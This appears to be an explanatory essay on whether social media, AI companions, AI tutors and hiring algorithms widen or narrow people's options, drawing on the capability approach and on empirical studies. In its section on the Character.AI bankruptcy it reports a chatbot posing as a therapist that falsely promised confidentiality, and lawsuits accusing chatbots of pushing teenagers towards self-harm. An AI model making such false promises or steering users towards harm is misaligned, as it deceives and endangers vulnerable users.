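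In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users spent more time with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone, and reported being somewhat happier. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports two larger experiments from the six weeks before the 2020 American election. People who left Facebook for all six weeks scored 0.060 SD better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week, a gain that would move someone from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. For Instagram the gain was 0.041 SD. The Facebook gain seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram gain from women under 25, though the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

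In these experiments, each person left while most of her friends stayed, so she got her time back but lost touch with whatever they were arranging without her. To separate these effects, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students to put a price on leaving alone and on leaving together, with real money at stake. According to a summary by the Hamilton Project, a policy programme at Brookings, users would pay an average of $55 for four weeks of TikTok, or $39 if fewer students on their campus used it. But the same users would pay $24 to have TikTok switched off for four weeks for everyone on campus, including themselves.

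These figures give a rough dollar estimate of the harm of being left out. Let A be the value of using TikTok while others use it, B the value of being without it while others use it, and C the value of nobody having it. Users would pay $55 to keep access, so A − B = 55. They would pay $24 to have it switched off for everyone, so C − A = 24. Adding the two gives C − B = 79, so for the average user, four weeks without TikTok are $79 worse when everyone else still has it than when nobody does. Economists usually count only the $55, which makes the app look like a clear benefit.

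Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, call this a "product market trap", in which many people feel pressed to use a product they would rather did not exist. When they asked students why they used such an app, the most common answer was fear of missing out. Some students may also have wanted help breaking a habit, but this can't be the whole explanation, because they could have taken money to quit on their own.

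The results come from just over 1,000 students, who live close together and can easily meet without an app. Four weeks is also short, and the average doesn't show that some students would hate to lose TikTok. But the finding fits *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on a proposed American ban of TikTok. People valued other social apps much more highly if everyone had to leave TikTok than if they left alone, so a rival app is a real alternative only when friends move too.

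This weakens the judge's inference, in the antitrust ruling, from Meta's usage figures that the company was giving its customers what they wanted. A student who is already on Instagram may well prefer Reels to her friends' posts and still wish that nobody used Instagram.

### People with few alternatives nearby

A student who would pay to switch off TikTok has hundreds of people her age within walking distance, but someone isolated by distance, disability or minority status may have nobody like her nearby. An online network can be a way around that bottleneck.

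Sara Czaja and colleagues measured such a gain in a randomised trial published in 2018. They gave 300 older Americans who lived alone and were at risk of isolation either a simple computer system, with e-mail, games and local information, or a printed folder with similar material. After six months, the computer group was less lonely and felt better supported than the folder group. After a year the groups no longer differed significantly, so the gain may not last without further help.

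For minorities, most of the evidence comes from surveys. In a 2013 American survey by the education group GLSEN, 50 per cent of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender young people had at least one close friend they knew only online, compared with 19 per cent of other young people. The survey can't show whether these friendships made anyone less lonely, but having them is a functioning in its own right. A teenager who is the only openly gay pupil in her school could hardly have had such friendships without the internet.

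Social media can also connect groups that live apart. Nejla Asimovic and colleagues randomly assigned Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to deactivate their accounts for a week in July 2019, around the commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide. People who deactivated viewed other ethnic groups less favourably than people who stayed on Facebook, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The effect seemed to depend on how ethnically mixed people's home areas were. For someone whose neighbours all belong to one group, Facebook may be one of the few places to meet people from other groups.

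A campus-wide switch-off would hurt people like these the most, and an average over all students would not show it. None of these studies tested a particular ranking algorithm, so the gains come from being able to reach people at all. A feed that fills up with strangers' videos could reduce those gains.

### AI companions

An *AI companion* is a chatbot that plays a lasting character, such as a friend, partner or mentor, and often remembers earlier conversations. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used one and more than half used them at least a few times a month. People use general assistants this way much less. In an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, only 1.9 per cent of messages were about relationships or personal reflection.

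AI companions can relieve loneliness in the moment. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. Feeling heard seems to explain much of this effect. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, most of them lonely, and 3 per cent said it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. But a survey of current users can't show what would have happened without the app, and it misses people who quit because it didn't help them.

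Trials lasting several weeks have found less benefit. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a randomised study in which 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia spent two weeks texting another first-year student chosen at random, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot did no better than the journal, and only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about nine per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

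In another trial, 183 people either talked to Replika or played word games every day for 21 days. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. A trial of this size would usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, so it rules out large harms and benefits but not modest ones.

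The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot does not make people feel known by another person, which would explain why the comfort fades. But the students at British Columbia had a campus full of potential friends, and they had a random peer to talk to only because the researchers arranged it. For someone housebound, the alternative to a chatbot is often having nobody to talk to. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that companions are very useful to isolated people, but that heavy, dependent use can make loneliness worse, especially for those who already lack support. Isolated people may therefore gain or lose the most from companions, but the trials described here did not recruit people cut off by distance or disability.

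### Whether AI displaces human contact

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adults who used Character.AI, a platform with many user-made characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at first tended to use it more for companionship and confide more in the chatbots later, after adjusting for how much they did both at the start. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person (a standardised association of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

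The study can't show whether chatbot use or lost contact came first, because the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey. Someone whose friends have moved away may turn to a chatbot because she is alone. The estimated effect on well-being through lost contact was only about 0.02 SD. Of the original participants, 63 per cent did not return, mostly because they had left the survey platform. Many users evidently don't stay attached, since 108 of the 439 had stopped using the chatbots.

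The strongest evidence of displacement comes from people who used AI mostly for work and practical tasks. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

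| Change relative to the one-day group | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 |
| In-person contact | +0.18 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 |

Giving up AI had no detectable effect on mood, general well-being or hours worked. The reduction in loneliness was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it.

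Participants' written comments suggest how this might work. About 8 per cent of those in the two-week group said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as recipes from family. Needing a recipe is also a reason to call someone. An assistant that answers at once is a better source of recipes, but it removes that reason to call. Others said they had more free time or were less distracted. About as many people reported little or no change in their social lives as reported an improvement.

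The effects are small, and their exact size is uncertain. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group, and the researchers' corrections can't rule out differences between the two sets of dropouts. They recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depend on it most, including some disabled users. Nobody has yet repeated the trial, but it randomised real users, and its results resemble those from people who left Facebook.

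Longer-term evidence on chatbots points the same way but is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which 981 people used a chatbot for different kinds of conversation. People who chose to use it more each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. The trial did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, so loneliness may have led people to use it more.

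Zhang and colleagues point out that when one person spends less time with others, her friends and relatives lose someone to talk to, whether or not they use AI themselves. In this sense, affiliation is a collective capability. As with TikTok, each person's choice may be reasonable for her, but everyone ends up with fewer people to talk to.

### A companion that depends on one company

Two people who lose touch when an app closes can find each other elsewhere, but a user can't take an AI companion to another service, because the character exists only in the company's model and its record of the user's conversations. The company can change the companion by updating the model, as Google updated Gemini in the middle of the Sierra Leone trial, or go out of business.

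Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to state attorneys general, the company's data include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Many users had confided in characters that played friends, therapists or romantic partners. The opinion piece *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts how consumer groups tested a character posing as a therapist, which said that anything they shared "stays just between you and me".

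No character can keep that promise, because the company holds the records and a bankruptcy court can approve their sale. The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for an independent ombudsman to advise on users' data. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed a transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The states also set nine conditions for any sale of user data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found none of them in the 48-page draft contract.

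The main bidder was Smirks and Pangs, a company incorporated on 13 November. Harrison Dupré reports that Character.AI tried to keep secret who was backing Smirks and Pangs until the judge made disclosure a condition of the bid, and that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI says that Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including the AI models, for more than $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property for $20 million. The court has yet to approve the sales and is due to hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

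The company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This is a fair point, because a companion that lost its record of past conversations would no longer be the same companion. But if a user deletes her chats to protect her privacy, she also ends the relationship, so she can have both privacy and continuity only if she trusts an owner she did not choose.

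The contract treats minors differently. Their accounts and data will not go to the buyer, which protects them from a stranger reading their conversations. They had already lost their companions in November 2025, when Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18. Some may be better off without the characters, since the company has settled lawsuits that accused its chatbots of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. But teenagers who relied on a character for company had no say in the decision.

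## How can one tell whether a tool narrows or widens what people can reach?

The teenagers who lost their Character.AI companions had one fewer option, but this doesn't show whether the service had widened or narrowed what they could do. To find out, one would have to compare everything they could have done with the service and without it. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) offers a formal model for such comparisons, which puts Sen's capability approach into notation that AI developers can use.

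### The set of lives open to a person

The model starts from a person's situation. Her resources, x, include money, books and any AI system she can afford, as well as information, such as knowing that a job is vacant. The model splits her conversion factors into traits, c, such as eyesight and literacy, and circumstances, s, such as roads, libraries and social norms. She picks a way of using her resources, f, and gets a bundle of functionings, b:

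b = f(x; s, c)

Her freedom, Q, is the set of all the bundles she could reach by choosing differently:

Q = {f(x; s, c), for every x she could obtain and every f she could choose}

A person can choose today which resources to use (x) and how to use them (f), but her traits (c) and her society (s) are fixed for the moment. A tool can change what she can reach (Q) by adding a resource, by changing her traits as she uses it, or by changing the society around her.

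A tool can give people more options without adding much of value. A smart speaker lets its owner play music without picking up a phone, which enlarges her capability set Q, but London and Heidari call this only a weak benefit. They say a meaningful benefit must improve a person's basic capabilities or help her pursue a life that she values on reflection. They suggest using Nussbaum's list to identify the basic capabilities.

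They also set two minimum conditions that any tool must meet to be morally permissible.

1. If a person could reach the threshold for every basic capability before the tool arrived, she must still be able to do so in at least one way.
2. For each of her best options, she must still have one that is at least as good. An option is among her best if no other is as good in every respect she cares about and better in at least one.

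The second condition lets people value several things without converting them into one score. A gain in income doesn't cancel the loss of a friend unless the person herself would accept the exchange.

### Before the tool, with it, and after the older routes close

London and Heidari compare a person's options before and after a single change, and leave out how actions and capabilities affect each other over a lifetime. But a tool can add an option this year and lead someone else to remove others next year. Detecting this requires comparing a person's options before the tool is introduced, after it is added, and after older options have been removed because of it.

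In a hypothetical example, a pupil lives in a village with a part-time mathematics teacher. She could also go to a boarding school in town on a government bursary. The ministry then supplies an AI tutor, and some years later it cuts the teacher's post and the bursary because pupils have the tutor. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| Option | Mathematics | Company | Lives at home | When it is open to her |
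|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village class | 1 | 2 | Yes | Before; with tutor |
| Boarding school | 4 | 3 | No | Before; with tutor |
| Farm work | 0 | 1 | Yes | Always |
| Village class and tutor | 3 | 2 | Yes | With tutor |
| Tutor alone | 2 | 1 | Yes | With tutor; after closure |

She has three options at first, five with the tutor and two after the closures. The second step is a clear gain, because she keeps everything she had and the village class with the tutor is better than the class alone. The third step breaks the second condition. The tutor alone teaches her more mathematics than the village class did but leaves her with less company, and it is worse than the boarding school in both mathematics and company.

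Suppose the thresholds are 1 for mathematics and 2 for company. Before the tutor, she could reach both in the village class or at boarding school. After the closures she can no longer reach both, which breaks the first condition too, and London and Heidari call that a serious moral wrong. If the threshold for company were 1, the tutor alone would be enough. So whether the first condition holds depends on the threshold for company, while the second fails either way.

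A ministry that looked only at test scores could miss this. A girl who would have stayed in the village class has improved from 1 to 2 in mathematics, but her options have narrowed. If she cared only about mathematics and could never leave home, she would be better off.

We must also check whether the tool caused the closures. If the teacher was about to retire and the ministry had no replacement, the post would have disappeared anyway. The baseline should therefore be what the pupil would have had at the same point without the tutor, which may be less than she had when it arrived.

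Older routes can also close without anyone deciding to close them. London and Heidari give the example of job vacancies moving online. A website that was once a convenience becomes the only way to find work, and its owner can then demand private information from job seekers. The website may work as it did before, but people now lose much more by refusing its terms.

### Human gatekeepers

Defenders of AI tools point out that teachers, admissions officers and managers also narrow people's options, and did so long before software. Jain and colleagues cite decades of studies in which American employers discriminated against racial minorities and women, with little improvement over 25 years. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, adds that traditional job interviews are not very effective at picking good workers, and that for many jobs, nobody may know how to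 do much better.

The objection is right that a tool should be compared with what it replaces. A tool that wrongly rejects one applicant in five may still be an improvement if managers wrongly rejected one in three. Public evidence also tends to make software look worse than people because, as Narayanan notes, researchers can measure bias more easily in one central system than in thousands of separate human decisions. In Doroudi and Brunskill's simulation, even a badly fitted mastery gate was fairer to slow learners than a teacher who set everyone the same modest number of tasks.

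But people's flaws alone don't show that a tool is better. Narayanan knows of no company selling machine-learning hiring tools that has let independent researchers check whether its scores predict job performance. Some of these tools judge applicants by how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Journalists who tested one video-interview tool found that it gave the same recording a much higher score after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf.

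Software can also be harder to argue with than a person. Narayanan describes automated systems that accused people of welfare fraud, often from faulty data, and gave them no chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, a scandal over one such system brought down the government in 2021. A human official can be just as stubborn, but an applicant can sometimes try another official. Similarly, an applicant rejected by one manager can try another with different prejudices, though the studies of discrimination suggest that managers often share the same prejudices.

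### Free choice and adapted preferences

Another defence is that people choose these tools. Nobody forces a student to ask a chatbot or a commuter to open a video app, so outsiders who call the result narrow may simply dislike other people's tastes.

One reply is that using something is weak evidence of wanting it. *Recommended Selves* (2026) notes that someone who watches a video to the end may enjoy such videos and want more, may have been drawn in without caring either way, may think it a waste of time and prefer something else, or may have hated it and watched anyway. A system that counts viewing time records the same signal in every case. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue more generally that research on recommender systems relies on the idea that satisfying preferences makes people better off, but has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related.

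London and Heidari's model separates a person's considered values, which she would endorse after informed reflection, from the passing preferences that guide many of her choices. Someone who wants to write a novel may still spend each evening scrolling. A tool that makes scrolling easier satisfies that passing preference without helping her write.

A person's considered values can themselves result from having few options. An *adapted preference* is one a person has come to hold because better things were out of reach, like the lowered expectations Sen described. A pupil who has never had a mathematics teacher may sincerely say, on reflection, that the AI tutor is all she needs. London and Heidari's model won't detect this, because it treats a person's values as fixed.

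A critic could abuse this reply by dismissing any preference he dislikes as adapted. It is better to test whether the preference is adapted. If the pupil spends a term in a good class and still prefers the tutor, her preference is much harder to explain as making do. If she changes her mind, the earlier survey had measured her expectations. This test isn't neutral either, because a term in a class can also create new habits.

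Suspecting an adapted preference is therefore a reason to offer people more options, but seldom a reason to take the tool away. London and Heidari would allow someone to override a competent adult's choice only if the adult lacks a relevant fact, there is no time to tell them, the person intervening knows what they would choose with full information, and the interference is proportionate. Their example is a man who pulls a friend off the wrong underground train as it is about to leave. A ministry that bans an app for adults would rarely meet these conditions, since it usually has time to explain its concerns and knows little about each user's values.

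### One algorithm for everyone

Jain and colleagues describe an algorithm that is not a severe bottleneck even though a whole society depends on it. In their imagined rich society, this algorithm scores everyone each year, and the top 99 per cent get a good material life and a free choice of work. The algorithm changes every year, so a different 1 per cent miss out.

This society has one decision-maker, one process and one criterion, but it still offers many kinds of people repeated chances at a life they value. Jain and colleagues argue that only this kind of pluralism is essential. Varied models, criteria and institutions matter only as ways to achieve it. A society with a hundred employers could fail their test if every employer accepted the same small group of people.

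The example depends mostly on different people missing out each year. If chance decided who missed out, about 10 per cent of people would miss out at least once in ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰), but only one person in 10,000 would miss out in both of any two given years. If the algorithm never changed, the same 1 per cent would be shut out for life. The yearly figures would be the same in both societies, so an auditor would have to follow the same people over time to tell the two societies apart.

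Applied to education, the example shows that a whole country could use one AI tutor without creating a severe bottleneck if the tutor taught nearly everyone well and its mistakes fell on different pupils each time. The tutoring systems described earlier don't meet the second requirement, because their errors fall more often on slow learners and weak readers.

The thought experiment also leaves out the power of whoever runs the algorithm. London and Heidari say that one person dominates another if he has enough control over her information or circumstances to make her choose what he prefers, whatever she values. The operator of the imagined algorithm could gain that power at any time by changing the rules. Fishkin's own theory requires several sources of authority as well as several paths, and this case is a good reason to keep both requirements.

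### Capacities and borrowed abilities

A tool can change the person who uses it even if it leaves all their earlier options available. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, argues that some environments are hostile to developing one's own capacities. She means the core capacities to know, to create, to form relationships and to exert one's will, which on her account make up a good human life. She is less concerned with skills like basket-weaving or coding, which societies have often lost without much harm.

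People develop these capacities by slow practice, usually alongside others who show them how to do something and why it is worth doing. Whether they practise depends partly on what their surroundings invite them to do, such as reading in a library or scrolling on a phone. Ferdman calls an environment *capacity-hostile* when it lastingly reduces invitations to practise and discourages people from making up the loss elsewhere.

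Ferdman's main example is an AI assistant that plans a person's day, career and dealings with friends. Someone who makes a plan weighs options, coordinates with other people and takes the blame if it fails, whereas someone who follows an assistant's plan mostly responds to prompts. Users could ask the assistant to make them more independent, but Ferdman thinks that few will, and that nobody should have to be a "virtuous superhero" to keep their abilities.

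Ferdman concedes that a washing machine removes drudgery, and that an assistant that handles the calendar may free its user to practise something better. But she worries about many kinds of everyday activity passing to machines at once. She also thinks an assistant could help if its makers designed it to do less as the user improves.

One could reply that abilities that depend on a tool count too. A wheelchair user can get to work, even though she needs the chair to do it. London and Heidari's model supports this, since an AI system is one of a person's resources and whatever she can do with it belongs in Q. They give the example of an older woman with early cognitive decline whose meal-planning assistant supplies an ability she is losing, which lets her go on living independently.

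Abilities that depend on a tool are less secure than a person's own, however. They last only while she can get the tool, and her own ability may fade in the meantime. In a study that Ferdman cites, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. Doctors working without the AI found such growths in about 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may have changed too, but the drop is consistent with doctors losing skill by relying on the tool.

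Evidence on ordinary users is mixed. Wharton's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?* describes research in which evaluators found advice from people who had learned about a topic from ChatGPT less persuasive than advice from people who had used Google, even when the facts were the same. But students in Contractor and Reyes's essay experiment learned more with ChatGPT.

Losing some abilities also matters more than losing others. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) argues that people need only avoid losing fundamental skills, a category it takes from debates about the aims of education. On this view, using a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator is harmless, but using a language model to write one's first academic essay is not.

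One can combine these positions by working out Q twice, once with the tool and once as it would be if the tool vanished tomorrow. The difference shows how much the person depends on the tool. For a calculator the difference is large but harmless, because calculators are cheap and no company can withdraw them all, whereas the same difference is a risk for an assistant that one company controls. London and Heidari similarly write that relying on an AI system for something critical makes a situation high-stakes, even if it was not before.

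This doesn't settle the whole disagreement. Ferdman thinks a good environment must encourage people to exercise their capacities, not just give them the opportunity. The capability approach is mostly concerned with the opportunity. Someone who could plan her own life but happily lets an assistant do it has lost nothing in Q, provided she could take the job back. We can't tell whether she is living less well by measuring her options, because that depends on what makes a life good.

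### Measuring options

Researchers can record what people do, but not everything they could have done. For example, they can see a pupil's exam results, but not the results she would have had if she had gone to boarding school instead.

One approach is to ask users in detail, as *CARE* does for reproductive-health tools. The researchers first used 369 common questions from a health website to work backwards from the goal of reproductive freedom to the functionings, capabilities, conversion factors and resources it requires. They then worked forwards from three existing tools (a specialised chatbot, ChatGPT-4o mini and Google Search) to see which capabilities each supported for 12 people aged 18 to 62.

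The same features widened some people's options and narrowed others'. The effects of an answer's length, format and tone, and of the way a tool presented its sources, depended partly on the user's job, gender identity and experience with AI. An average satisfaction score would hide these differences. With only 12 participants, the study can show that the differences exist but not how common they are. It also can't detect adapted preferences.

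Vineis and Tolomei (2026), in *From Engagement to Empowerment*, do similar groundwork for recommender systems. They match a system's components to concepts from the capability approach, so designers can see where it constrains people's real freedom. They conclude that evaluation has to go beyond engagement and that users should take part in it. This position paper offers guidance on what to measure but reports no results.

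Simulation can compare what people can reach with a tool and without it. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) simulates travellers' days with and without a recommender that suggests where to go. It also tests when the recommender should make no suggestion, and which kinds of traveller gain most when it makes none. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025) simulates policies on homelessness. It uses each person's resources and conversion factors, the circumstances that affect how well she can use those resources, to work out what she can do. Such models can show the options people didn't take, but their results are only as good as their assumptions about conversion factors.

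A simpler measure would do for many questions. A researcher could list the ways a pupil might learn mathematics and record the travel time, fees and entry requirements for each, before the AI tutor is introduced and every year afterwards. This would miss subtler obstacles, such as a father who won't let his daughter go to boarding school, but it would show that a route was closing while there was still time to object. London and Heidari warn against using their conditions as an automatic compliance check, and offer them as a shared vocabulary for developers and ethicists.

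### Three ratings

One can apply Fishkin's terms without measuring Q completely. The ratings below are rough judgments of three tools as people use them now, and they would need revising whenever an alternative closed.

| Tool | Pervasiveness | Strictness | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé-screening software at large employers | High | High | Unproven |
| Mastery gate in MATHia | Moderate | Moderate | Fairly good |
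| "For You" feed on X | High | Low | Disputed |

Résumé-screening software rates worst. Many large employers buy it from the same few suppliers, and Jain and colleagues write that screening tools often reject most applicants. Rating its pervasiveness properly requires a list of which employers use which program. Rating its strictness requires following the same applicants across employers and counting how many get no interview anywhere. A single firm can't do this because it doesn't see its competitors' rejections. If every firm's software marks down people with gaps in their employment, a parent returning to work is rejected everywhere, even though the rule looks small and reasonable to each firm. Jain and colleagues therefore want the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to collect the data.

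Showing that hiring software is legitimate requires evidence that its scores predict good work, ideally including the later performance of some people it would have rejected. The commission's usual test, the four-fifths rule, only compares selection rates between groups. An employer may be at legal risk if one group's rate is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's. If 50 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women pass, for example, the ratio is 0.76, which is below the threshold. A program could satisfy this rule while rejecting the same people at every firm, as long as it rejected equal proportions of each group.

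MATHia's gate affects many pupils, but only in one subject. How pervasive it is depends on how many schools use MATHia as the main course and how many use it as extra practice. Records of how often teachers or the program move pupils on before mastery would show how strict the gate is. Its legitimacy rests on the tests of its predictions described earlier, which were mostly favourable. Evidence is missing on how pupils just above and just below the threshold later do in an examination without the program.

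X's feed reaches a great many people, and any of them can leave it with one tap. To rate its pervasiveness, researchers need to know how many users have no other regular source of news. Strictness depends on how many users know about the chronological feed and how often they use it. Legitimacy is harder to rate because people disagree about what a feed is for. X can show that its feed works if the purpose is to hold attention. But if the purpose is to inform people or to give them what they value on reflection, outsiders would need the live system's weights and users' own judgments of what it showed them and what it left out to tell whether it works.

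## What can be done to keep the routes open?

Fishkin's two ways of loosening a bottleneck, helping people through it and helping them around it, also apply to AI tools. Developers can redesign a tool so that more people benefit from it. Schools and employers can keep other routes open alongside it, and legislators can require either. Researchers have proposed many such remedies but tested few of them.

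### Auditing an AI tutor

Ratti and Graves want companies to audit their own tools in four steps.

1. The developers write a detailed account of how they built the tool, from the choice of goal to the final checks.
2. Software searches that document for passages that deal with conversion factors or take them for granted. The auditors choose the search terms with the help of other experts.
3. Ethicists or social scientists analyse these passages and compare them with what users need in order to benefit.
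4. The auditors and the developers discuss the results, for example in a workshop, and revise the design.

One example is an imagined meal service for diabetes patients. Records that export cleanly from a hospital's system are convenient training data, whereas scanned records are full of gaps and mistakes. But the scans may come from underserved areas, so a team that skips them may leave out the patients with the fewest resources. A test result may also be missing because the patient had no transport to the clinic, ignored medical advice, or measured her blood sugar at home without reporting it.

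The table applies the audit to an invented AI tutor for rural schools.

| Stage | What the developers wrote | What they assumed | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise mathematics scores in grade 8 | A teacher has time to run the sessions | Budget for an adult to supervise and charge the tablets |
| Data | Used chats from pilot schools in the capital | Rural pupils ask for help in the same way | Collect chats in village schools |
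| Cleaning | Removed sessions under five minutes | Short sessions mean boredom | Compare them with power cuts and data limits |
| Model | Chose a large model on a remote server | The connection lasts a whole lesson | Store exercises on the tablet |
| Checks | Measured gains among pupils who finished | Pupils who dropped out would have gained as much | Test the whole class |

The first row reflects the trial in Sierra Leone, which relied on a monitor in every school.

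Ratti and Graves report no trial of their audit, so it is unclear whether it would change designs or help users. The second step looks weakest, because software can find only what the developers wrote down, and people seldom write down what they take for granted. A team that never thought about electricity won't mention it. The auditors could still notice the gap in the third step, when they work out separately what users need. But a fixed checklist would be more reliable than a search for words.

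The auditors would also work inside the company, which is free to ignore them. Ratti and Graves accept this because they want developers to think about ethics during their daily work, beyond what the law requires. An audit of the design also can't cover what others later do with the tool, such as a ministry closing a teaching post because pupils have the tutor.

### Sharing the design with users

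A company's staff usually come up with the idea for a recommender system. They test it on stored data, perhaps show it to a small group, and then give some users the new version and compare their clicks, viewing time or purchases with those of other users. Users have little say in the design beyond the behaviour the staff choose to measure.

Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recommending With, Not For* that users, the people whose work a recommender system ranks, and others it affects should help set its goals and judge its results. This method, called participatory design or co-design, began in Scandinavia, where early projects helped trade unions influence the technology their members used at work. On a job board, for example, job seekers might want the company to count interviews instead of clicks on vacancies.

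This would help because a company that counts only clicks can't discover that people wanted something else. But Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that the field has few examples of working systems that incorporate a wide range of values. Workshops also attract people with time to attend, and those people may have adapted their preferences to the tools they already know. Including people who stopped using the tool, or never could use it, would help with both problems.

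### Controls and how much they change

User controls let people change a ranking without taking part in its design. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls in 2022 with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the viewing history prevented 29 per cent. The "dislike" and "not interested" buttons, the obvious ones to press, prevented only 12 and 11 per cent. YouTube may have improved these controls since.

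Platforms know how many people use such controls but seldom publish the figures. About a quarter of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' study had been using the chronological feed. Most other controls probably have a smaller share of users, because X puts the chronological feed in a tab next to the algorithmic one, while other settings are often several menus deep.

Bluesky, a smaller social network, goes further by letting anyone build a feed that others can use. Users can choose from more than two rankings, but they must still know that other feeds exist and look for one.

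### Keeping other routes open

Phone and satellite lessons have worked without AI, and adult support seems to affect how much pupils get out of AI tutors. A ministry therefore has good reason to keep paying for teachers and phone tutors after it buys software. It could also promise not to close a teaching post until a trial has compared pupils who have only the AI tutor with pupils who have a teacher. This would cost more, since the ministry would pay for both staff and software for some years.

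Offline software is a cheaper safeguard. Kolibri, a free learning platform from the non-profit Learning Equality, runs on a computer in the school and needs no internet connection. But a language model that runs on a cheap device must be small, and small models did badly in several of the tests described earlier, such as the one on university recommendations. Stored lessons, with a simple test that students must pass before moving on, may be a better backup than a weak chatbot.

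If every employer uses similar hiring software, one applicant can't keep routes open for herself. Jain and colleagues list five things that could vary in such a system. The school examples are additions to their list.

| What varies | Hiring | Schools |
|---|---|---|
| Components of the algorithm | Firms train their software for different goals | Tutors run on different models |
| Criteria | One firm looks for numerical skill, another for teamwork | Pupils can show mastery in an exam or a project |
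| Process | Applicants can explain a gap in employment | Teachers can overrule the gate |
| Decision-makers | Competing firms use different suppliers | Schools choose their own tutor |
| Opportunity | Different kinds of people get repeated chances at work they value | Different kinds of pupils can reach the next course |

Jain and colleagues hold that only plural opportunity is necessary and that the other four are means to it, as their thought experiment was meant to show. Buying from different suppliers may not be enough, because language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

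A single algorithm can spread opportunity if it includes some randomness. Suppose ten employers use the same program, and it scores a qualified applicant just below the cut-off, though it can't reliably distinguish her from the people just above. All ten reject her. If each firm instead drew its own lots within that uncertain group, giving everyone in it an even chance, the probability that all ten reject her would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The firms would interview as many people as before, and the quality of those people should not fall as long as the program really can't distinguish between people in the uncertain group.

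Using different hiring models need not reduce accuracy. Jain and colleagues cite research showing that models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. They add that it is in firms' own interest to use different models, because a candidate whom every model ranks first can accept only one job.

Jain and colleagues argue for the proposal but report no experiment testing it. Randomness could supply some of the missing evidence. If a tutoring company let a few randomly chosen pupils through a mastery gate slightly early, it could see whether they did worse in the next unit, and so whether the threshold was in the right place.

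### European rules for feeds and for software in schools

The European Union has the most detailed rules on feeds. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms must state their main ranking criteria, say why some count more than others, and explain how users can change them. The smallest companies are exempt. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests.

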